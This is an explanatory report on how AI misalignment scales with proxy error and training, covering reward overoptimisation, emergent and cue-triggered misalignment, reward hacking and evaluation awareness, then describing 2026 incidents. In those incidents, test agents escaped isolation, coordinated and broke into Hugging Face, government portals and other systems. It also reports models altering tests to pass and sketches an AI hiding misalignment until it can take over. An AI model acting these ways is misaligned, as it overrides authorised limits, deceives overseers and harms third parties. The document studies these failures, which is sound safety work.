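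The shape of the frontier also determines whether the loss is gradual. Suppose people value features a and b at 2a + b, and the squares of a and b can add up to at most 1, so that the frontier is a quarter circle. An AI that weights a and b equally, halving the ratio between the weights, still achieves 95% of the best value. One that values them at a + 2b achieves 80%. If the frontier is instead the straight line a + b = 1, an AI that gives a even slightly more weight than b puts everything into a and achieves 100%, but one that gives b slightly more weight puts everything into b and achieves 50%. A small change in the weights can therefore halve the value achieved.

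### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences an AI's objective must contain for the AI to be safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions. With such an objective, a developer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but the AI may find a harmful strategy that nobody thought to rule out. For example, an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software might be scored on avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. It could score highly by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then altering the simulator so that the tests still pass.

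Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best result an agent can expect if it knows nothing about the world or what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the best expected result when a highly capable agent knows the world perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to human preferences, and so rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be close to zero and contemporary value to be much higher. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two, so on their account only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

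They then prove a lower bound on the number of bits of information about human preferences that the objective must contain. Let T be the safety threshold, let m be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and let A be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Then

bits ≥ (1/A) × [T log₂(T/m) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − m))].

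The factor in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. In simple cases it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/A accounts for the fact that the outcome the designer picks may turn out to be impossible, so she needs alternatives. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, she needs to list about a million safe outcomes.

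For the grid software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The bound is that large only with extreme inputs. With m = 0.001, T = 0.5 and A = one in a billion, it comes to about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. In their simple case, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough. It would take a terabyte only if one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. It is conceivable that safe outcomes are that rare, if nearly all possible outcomes are random noise, but nobody has estimated their rarity.

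The bound also assumes that learning whether people like one outcome reveals nothing about whether they like any other. People's preferences plainly don't work this way, and Shah's case for learned values depends on the fact that they don't. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Learning how people rate one outcome then reveals how they rate everything in its group, but nothing about other groups. The bound keeps the same form, with the attainability of a group replacing that of a single outcome.

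Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes are probably attainable together or not at all. But if attainability varies within a group, it makes a large difference. Suppose each outcome has an independent one in a million chance of being attainable and each group contains ten million outcomes. Then almost every group contains at least one attainable outcome, and the factor 1/A falls from a million to about 1. The difficulty of specifying a safe objective therefore depends on how well an AI can generalise from what people tell it, which Marklund and colleagues mostly leave for future work.

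Even where the bound is large, it has no threshold. With the same m and A as before, a value of 0.1 requires at least 0.5 billion bits, 0.5 requires at least 4 billion, and 0.9 requires at least 8.5 billion, so an objective with somewhat more information could achieve a somewhat better result. These values are averages, however. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, so an average of 0.5 means an even chance of each, and a higher average means a higher chance of a safe outcome.

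### Goldilocks' law

If a very capable AI with a flawed objective is dangerous and a powerless one is useless, something in between might be better than either. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' law. They consider an AI that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from its starting behaviour),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The starting behaviour is a random choice among the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ that give a better result than contemporary value, provided that the policies the AI starts with sometimes differ in quality. The solution to this problem is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to policies instead of states and with λ in place of k.

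A larger version of the railway example shows the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states. People and the AI both rate 500 of them at 0.8 and 499 at 0. The last state is a trap, which people rate at 0 and the AI rates at 1.

| Power k | Expected human rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.02 |

People gain almost everything they can by k = 5, and extra power then adds almost nothing until the trap starts to dominate. In the original railway example, the expected human rating falls from the beginning because the trap is one of only four states.

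The trap becomes as likely as all the good states together at about k = 31. With a million states, the same proportion of good ones and still only one trap, this would happen at about k = 66. So making the error a thousand times rarer only about doubles the power the AI can safely have. Better alignment adds some margin in this model, but developers would use it up quickly if they kept increasing the system's power.

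Goldilocks' law doesn't specify the right value of λ or the size of the gain. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires people to notice in time and the AI to let them stop it. Results in the table are still excellent shortly before they deteriorate, so a developer watching only results would see little reason to stop. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their analysis applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further training, since these don't explicitly optimise any objective after deployment.

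### Rare but very large errors

Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. From that score they subtract a penalty based on the language model's KL divergence from the original model, to keep it close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty may fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as extreme financial returns do.

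Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then has a one in a billion chance. If the language model produces such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15. Larger errors allow the same gain with less divergence. An error above a million has a one in 10¹⁸ chance, but if the model makes one in every 100,000 answers this kind, the gain is still at least about 10 and the divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers are no better than before. In "Catastrophic Goodhart", Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high score at almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original. "Catastrophic" in the title means that all the benefit of training disappears, which is much milder than a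 catastrophe for humanity.

If the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true quality of the answers, stronger optimisation keeps improving quality. Suppose quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If an answer scores 10 points above average, 5 of those points are expected to come from quality and 5 from error. If the errors have twice the spread of quality, only 2 points are expected to come from quality. In this model, larger errors reduce the benefit of optimisation but never eliminate it.

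This result depends on the errors being independent of answer quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only among mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive reward-model errors, so selecting for a high enough score yields no improvement.

They also tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a language model looked light-tailed, though the larger reward model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores also found nothing worth exploiting. A model that used the best string found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points for a KL divergence of about 13. But the search couldn't cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Kwa and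 colleagues think errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, which might explain why over-optimisation has occurred in experiments even though the tails look light.

Developers could cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail, but this helps only if extreme values don't matter. For example, an AI that traded shares with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

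### Quantilisers

A KL penalty limits only the average departure from the original behaviour, so it allows a model to make a one in a billion event ten million times more likely, as in the example above. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, presents a design by Jessica Taylor that limits how much more likely any event can become. She worries about an AI that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it crashes the market.

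Taylor's quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take in the same situation. It ranks them by its objective and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1%, so no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution has a one in a million chance of disaster, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds however large the error in the objective is, even if the disaster scores highest.

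In the 1,000-state example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses among the trap and 99 good states. It picks the trap 1% of the time, and its expected human rating is 0.79, as good as the Boltzmann optimiser's at k = 10. With q = 0.001, it picks the trap every time.

The guarantee applies to a single choice. A quantiliser that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The guarantee also offers little protection when the action people want is as rare as the one they fear. If a human would come up with a brilliant plan one time in a million, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million to find it regularly. At that q, a disaster that a human would cause one time in a million could become certain. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the things no human would think of, which people hope superintelligence will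 do.

Cross and colleagues recommend such designs partly because they might be easier to correct after someone discovers a mistake. But it isn't clear how to build one. A discussion in Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantiliser as an open problem.

### Steepness and probability

The railway example shows where a steep response curve can come from. Consider only two of its states, the crash and the one where both trains go straight on, and let r be the AI's rating of the crash. If the two are equally likely at first, the Boltzmann optimiser avoids a crash with probability

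1 / (1 + e^(−k(0.9 − r))).

This is an S-shaped curve whose steepness is the optimising power k. At k = 10, raising r from 0.8 to 1.0 cuts the chance of avoiding a crash from 73% to 27%. At k = 50, it cuts the chance from 99.3% to 0.7%. More power makes the threshold sharper but leaves it at r = 0.9. An AI that rates the crash below 0.9 therefore becomes safer as it becomes more powerful. To avoid a crash 99.9% of the time, it must rate the crash below 0.21 at k = 10, but only below 0.76 at k = 50.

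The correct rating is 0, so an AI has to be very wrong about the crash to cross the threshold. Cross and colleagues get catastrophe from small errors because they measure error by how many states the AI misjudges, and let it misjudge those few by any amount. If the AI's rating of every state were instead within 0.05 of the human rating, it could overrate its favourite state by at most 0.05 and underrate the humans' favourite by at most 0.05. Even with unlimited power, it would then choose a state that humans rate at most 0.1 below their favourite, so outcomes would be graded rather than bimodal. But developers would need a guarantee that covers every state the AI could bring about, which sampling can't provide.

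None of these models gives the probability that training produces a fatal error. Cross and colleagues point out that calculating it would require a probability distribution over the values an AI might end up with. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, which may make an isolated spike unlikely. But the probability that a bias towards simplicity assigns to any particular function depends on the language used to describe functions, and in principle one can choose a language that makes that probability as high or as low as one likes.

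The risk from small errors depends on whether they occur together, as well as on how common they are. Suppose there are a million terrible states, and the AI has a one in a million chance of rating each one above every good state. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one such error. If the states instead fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the AI gets each whole group right or wrong together, the chance is 0.1%. Grouped errors would also be much easier to find. A tester who checked 1,000 states at random would have about a 63% chance of hitting a misrated group of that size, compared with 0.1% for a single misrated state.

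## Whether misalignment in trained models comes by degrees or in jumps

Theorems about proxies don't show which errors training actually produces. Researchers can find out part of this by varying one aspect of training, such as the share of bad examples, and counting how often the model misbehaves. If misbehaviour rises steadily as that factor increases, developers get some warning before it becomes serious. If it stays at zero until the factor reaches a certain level and then rises sharply, a small change in training may be enough to make a model that looks safe misbehave often.

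### Optimising a reward model too hard

Some of the first careful measurements concern the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this model's scores as the true reward and used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

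They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Both ways, the true reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R is the gain in true reward, the curves that fitted best were

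best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. A developer who overshoots to twice the KL divergence at the peak still keeps 83% of the maximum gain, and loses all of it only at four times that divergence. With reinforcement learning, the developer keeps 92% at twice the peak's divergence and loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times. Once the gain falls below zero, the model is worse than it was before training, and the formulas set no limit on how much worse it can get.

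This is a smooth dose-response relationship. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. β also fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. In the 1,000-state railway example, by contrast, the result stayed excellent for a long time and then collapsed because of a single trap. The absence of a collapse in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the proxies made moderate errors about many answers. But a sample of 60,000 answers will almost certainly miss a trap that the original model produces once in a billion answers, so the experiment cannot rule out rare, very large errors.

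The same kind of curve appears in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences between answers as the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the evidence for a smooth rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

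Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Pressure beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

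They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the humans and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M. The fit was slightly looser when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well.

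Under this rule, more data adds very little room. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by at most about 0.7, whether the developer starts with a thousand comparisons or a million. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons. In the railway example, making the trap rarer added similarly little room.

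### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A reward model's errors concern the task its developers trained it for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that errors can also spread to unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it a little further on only 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked it about other things. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

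When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain it. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they fixed in advance.

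*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) kept GPT-4o's training set at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. The model became mildly misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it took 75%. At 5%, its misalignment score on 44 test questions was still zero, though a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with toxic characters had already grown noticeably stronger. The internal change therefore had a much lower threshold than the visible behaviour, or none at all.

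Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, claim to have located thresholds by fine-tuning GPT-4o on data that was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct. They trained models on 35 combinations of subject, type of error and share of correct data, three times each. In their conclusion they describe a dramatic loss of safety when 10% of the data is wrong, but in the caption to their graph they report noticeable moral misalignment only above 75%, and none for code. This inconsistency makes their work poor evidence for a threshold at any particular level.

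A model can also learn more or less from the same bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. They used 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and a few runs of another open model, Phi-4. In most cases misalignment grew smoothly as the loss fell, following a logarithmic curve. In some runs the loss dropped and levelled off too quickly to show much of a curve.

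Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning rate during training, hoping to find a version of the Qwen model that had learned to give bad financial advice just as well but stayed better aligned in general. They found no meaningful example. This agrees with earlier reports, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to a single task.

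There is less evidence about model size. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner's group studied models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and that models with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. So the effect doesn't require a very large model. These figures don't show whether the effect grows steadily with size, because testing that would require using the same data, training and questions for every model.

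### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A small amount of good data seems able to repair a model that bad data has misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

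A low score after such a repair may mean only that the test questions no longer trigger the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then looked aligned on ordinary questions, but the misalignment came back when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code training data.

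Mixing good data with bad from the start had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained three models for each mixture and asked each model each of eight questions 100 times.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
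| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Judged by the ordinary questions alone, even 90% insecure code looks nearly harmless. In the Python format, the misalignment rate rises with the share of insecure code, but for GPT-4o it barely changes between 20% and 90%. The curve is smooth on average, but if a model trained without insecure code would almost never misbehave, most of the rise must happen below 20%. Even models trained on only 5% insecure code were misaligned in this format.

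The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Developers sometimes try to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way showed no misalignment on ordinary tests, but that the instruction became a cue for it. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger misalignment if its form was similar. The effect was weaker but still present when the model learned from its own answers or from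 examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their leading models.

These models passed the ordinary tests because the tests lacked a cue. They gave no sign of knowing that anyone was testing them. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell a test from real use, could get the same clean score by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and suspects one in a share q of tests. The measured rate is

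(1 − q) × m.

If training against misbehaviour cuts the measured rate from 10% to 1%, the model's underlying rate of misbehaviour may have fallen tenfold. But the model may also still misbehave 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and have gone from recognising no tests to recognising 90% of them and behaving well in those. Better alignment and better test detection can produce the same score, so a dose-response curve drawn from such scores could slope the wrong way.

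Researchers who know the training data can look for cues that resemble it, as Dubiński and colleagues did. If a model checks for differences between tests and real use, making a test realistic enough to go undetected is harder, because researchers may not know which differences the model relies on.

### Cut-offs and averages

Some of the apparent thresholds may come from how researchers count misaligned answers. Usually, another AI model scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 and is reasonably coherent. Suppose all of a model's answers are coherent, their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and the average score falls steadily as the training data gets worse.

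| Average alignment score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.003% |
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

The average drops by ten points each time, but a researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would see almost nothing until the average reached about 50, and then a rapid rise. Nadaf describes a further distortion in his experiments, where the judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often it gave one particular score.

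He therefore preferred a continuous measure, which compares the probability a model assigns to a misaligned answer with the probability it assigns to an aligned one. He calculated how far the first training step on insecure code would shift this measure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each of 75 groups of questions. The results predicted fairly well which questions would shift most during the full training run, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was the same at step 20 as at step 375, so there was no sign of a late, sudden change in which questions were affected. Much of this predictive success came from some questions being easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. By the judge's scores, the insecure code was not worse than the same code with an educational explanation.

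Averages can also hide real jumps. If a model switches from good to bad answers at a different share of bad data for each of eight questions, its average rate of bad answers climbs in eight modest steps and looks fairly gradual. Dubiński and colleagues found that the average rate of misalignment rose steadily, but misalignment on some individual questions appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a certain level. On others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. For example, GPT-4o's answers about what it would do with a single wish could become less misaligned as the researchers added more insecure code. They trained extra models at three of the shares to check that chance did not explain these differences.

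A single score can also combine very different kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds separately across eight open models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. The total might therefore stay steady while rude answers fall and deception, which matters far more for takeover, rises sharply.

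### A shared persona

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text they first train on. If a model then has to learn insecure code or bad medical advice, imitating a villain more often is an efficient way to predict the examples, so the model also shows the villain's other habits more often.

Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues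 (2026) strengthened individual features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web pages for the text most closely connected with these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tried to find the persona before any bad training. He had the Qwen model read the same sentences, once told that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he removed these differences throughout training on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions from the model's activity had no effect. When he added the differences to a model that had received no bad training, misalignment rose with the amount he added, reaching 45.4%.

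The second result is stronger evidence than the first. Removing the persona also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf may have prevented that learning altogether rather than just its spread to other subjects, and he tested only one model. The experiments in which researchers add a persona agree with one another, and they show misalignment growing gradually as the persona gets stronger.

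If the persona explanation is right, one internal change corrupts a model's answers about medicine, money and politics together, so its errors form one very large group. A handful of varied questions should then be enough to find them, as with the grouped errors in the mathematical models. Conditional misalignment makes this less reassuring, because if the errors depend on a cue, the questions can miss all of them.

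*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments that produced emergent misalignment, though small changes to the training data strongly affected the result. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Models may therefore sometimes appear to jump between good and bad states because of features of the data unrelated to morality.

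### Cheating at realistic tasks

Commercial developers are more likely to train a model to reward hack by accident than to train it on thousands of answers designed to be harmful. A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in the way its developers score it. Wang and colleagues studied a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that was trained on programming tasks with a weak grader. The grader didn't detect when the model altered the tests its code had to pass, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time. An otherwise identical model trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

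The cheating model and the honest model both scored zero on the main test for emergent misalignment, but they differed on more specific tests. The cheating model more often claimed to have answers that it could only have got from tools it didn't have, and it was more likely to remove safety checks to improve its results on another goal. Both tendencies grew during training, while false claims about tools became less common in the honest model. GPT-4o showed the same two problems after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating, and its toxic persona feature became more active even though its score on the main test stayed at zero.

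Cheating had a graded effect on the behaviours that the specific tests measured. The main test showed no effect at any dose. It showed no threshold because of the questions the researchers chose to ask, so the zero result does not establish a safe region.

When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, o3-mini models became more misaligned as training went on. Some models' written reasoning referred to playing a "bad boy" character. Misalignment increased more in versions without safety training, which suggests that a model's starting character matters when it learns from its own answers.

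Training on ordinary human mistakes seems less dangerous, though the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the standard GPT-4o on flawed code and wrong mathematics written by people, and found less than 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most unpopular chemistry answers from Stack Exchange caused broad misalignment. The most popular answers also caused it, to a lesser extent, so it is hard to explain the effect by errors alone.

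### Systems that could take over

All these experiments vary something about training and measure how often a model misbehaves, so they show how alignment changes with its causes. The response curve is a separate relationship, and it may be steep even if alignment changes smoothly with its causes. Suppose that in the steep world from the opening section, where k = 10, worsening data lowers alignment quality by 0.2 units at a time.

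| Alignment quality relative to the threshold | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.95 |
| +0.1 | 0.73 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 |
| −0.3 | 0.05 |

Each step reduces alignment by the same amount, but the middle one worsens the outcome about twice as much as either of the others, and the three together take the outcome from excellent to disastrous. Researchers who studied only how the data affected alignment would report a linear relationship. They cannot measure the outcome column in a model that has no power over anyone, because its worst answers do limited harm and they can delete the model afterwards.

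Greater ability might also change the first curve. Gao and colleagues measured errors in models that were too weak to deliberately manipulate their proxy. They warn that their formulas may break down once models can do this, and they mention that Pan and colleagues had already found sudden transitions in some reinforcement-learning environments. Their comparison of language models is mildly reassuring, because one with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. But two small models are a weak basis for predicting what happens once manipulation becomes possible.

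Emergently misaligned models also don't behave much like the AI in takeover arguments. When asked for a quick way to make money, one of Wang and colleagues' models suggested robbing a bank. An AI that wanted power and understood its situation would have good reason to give harmless answers, such as freelance work, until it could take over successfully. Its misalignment might increase gradually throughout training without any visible misbehaviour, in which case the first jump anyone saw would be its attempt to take over.

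## What failures of frontier systems have looked like so far

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the computer systems of organisations that had nothing to do with their work. Unlike experiments on isolated models, these incidents are evidence of how much harm real failures do, how long people take to notice them, and how much of the damage people can repair.

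### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, with safeguards weakened to measure the most they could do, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

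Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check their methods, so the attack did not improve their results.

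The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some other private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The harm was modest, but OpenAI missed several chances to prevent it.

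| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | One team noticed, but security leaders did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Repaired the service and resumed testing |
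| 8 July | Regained access to the internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's early July repair kept the agents off the internet for only about a day after testing resumed. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's own report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week after the cutoff, and only because of an alert about its own network. It then shut down the family of models that had driven the attack and rebuilt the systems they had compromised.

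OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The impossible tasks were not rare, though, since its models had never solved 22% of the tasks in the test. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what had gone wrong.

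The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted a message that the first treated as permission. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. A developer who tested each agent alone would have missed this influence and could have badly underestimated how many would take part once they could communicate.

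### Breaches that took months to find

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI logged the case in August but did not notify Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

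Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

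By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of incidents had 19 entries. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. On 26 June, for example, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. Another model got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In both cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was acceptable, but the model went ahead. The automated grader that scored the hospital task did not consistently flag the behaviour, so training could have rewarded it.

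The public list also seems to be incomplete. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the state's figures are right, about a third of the cases are public, and the rest could be milder or more serious than those.

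### How often agents misbehave in tests

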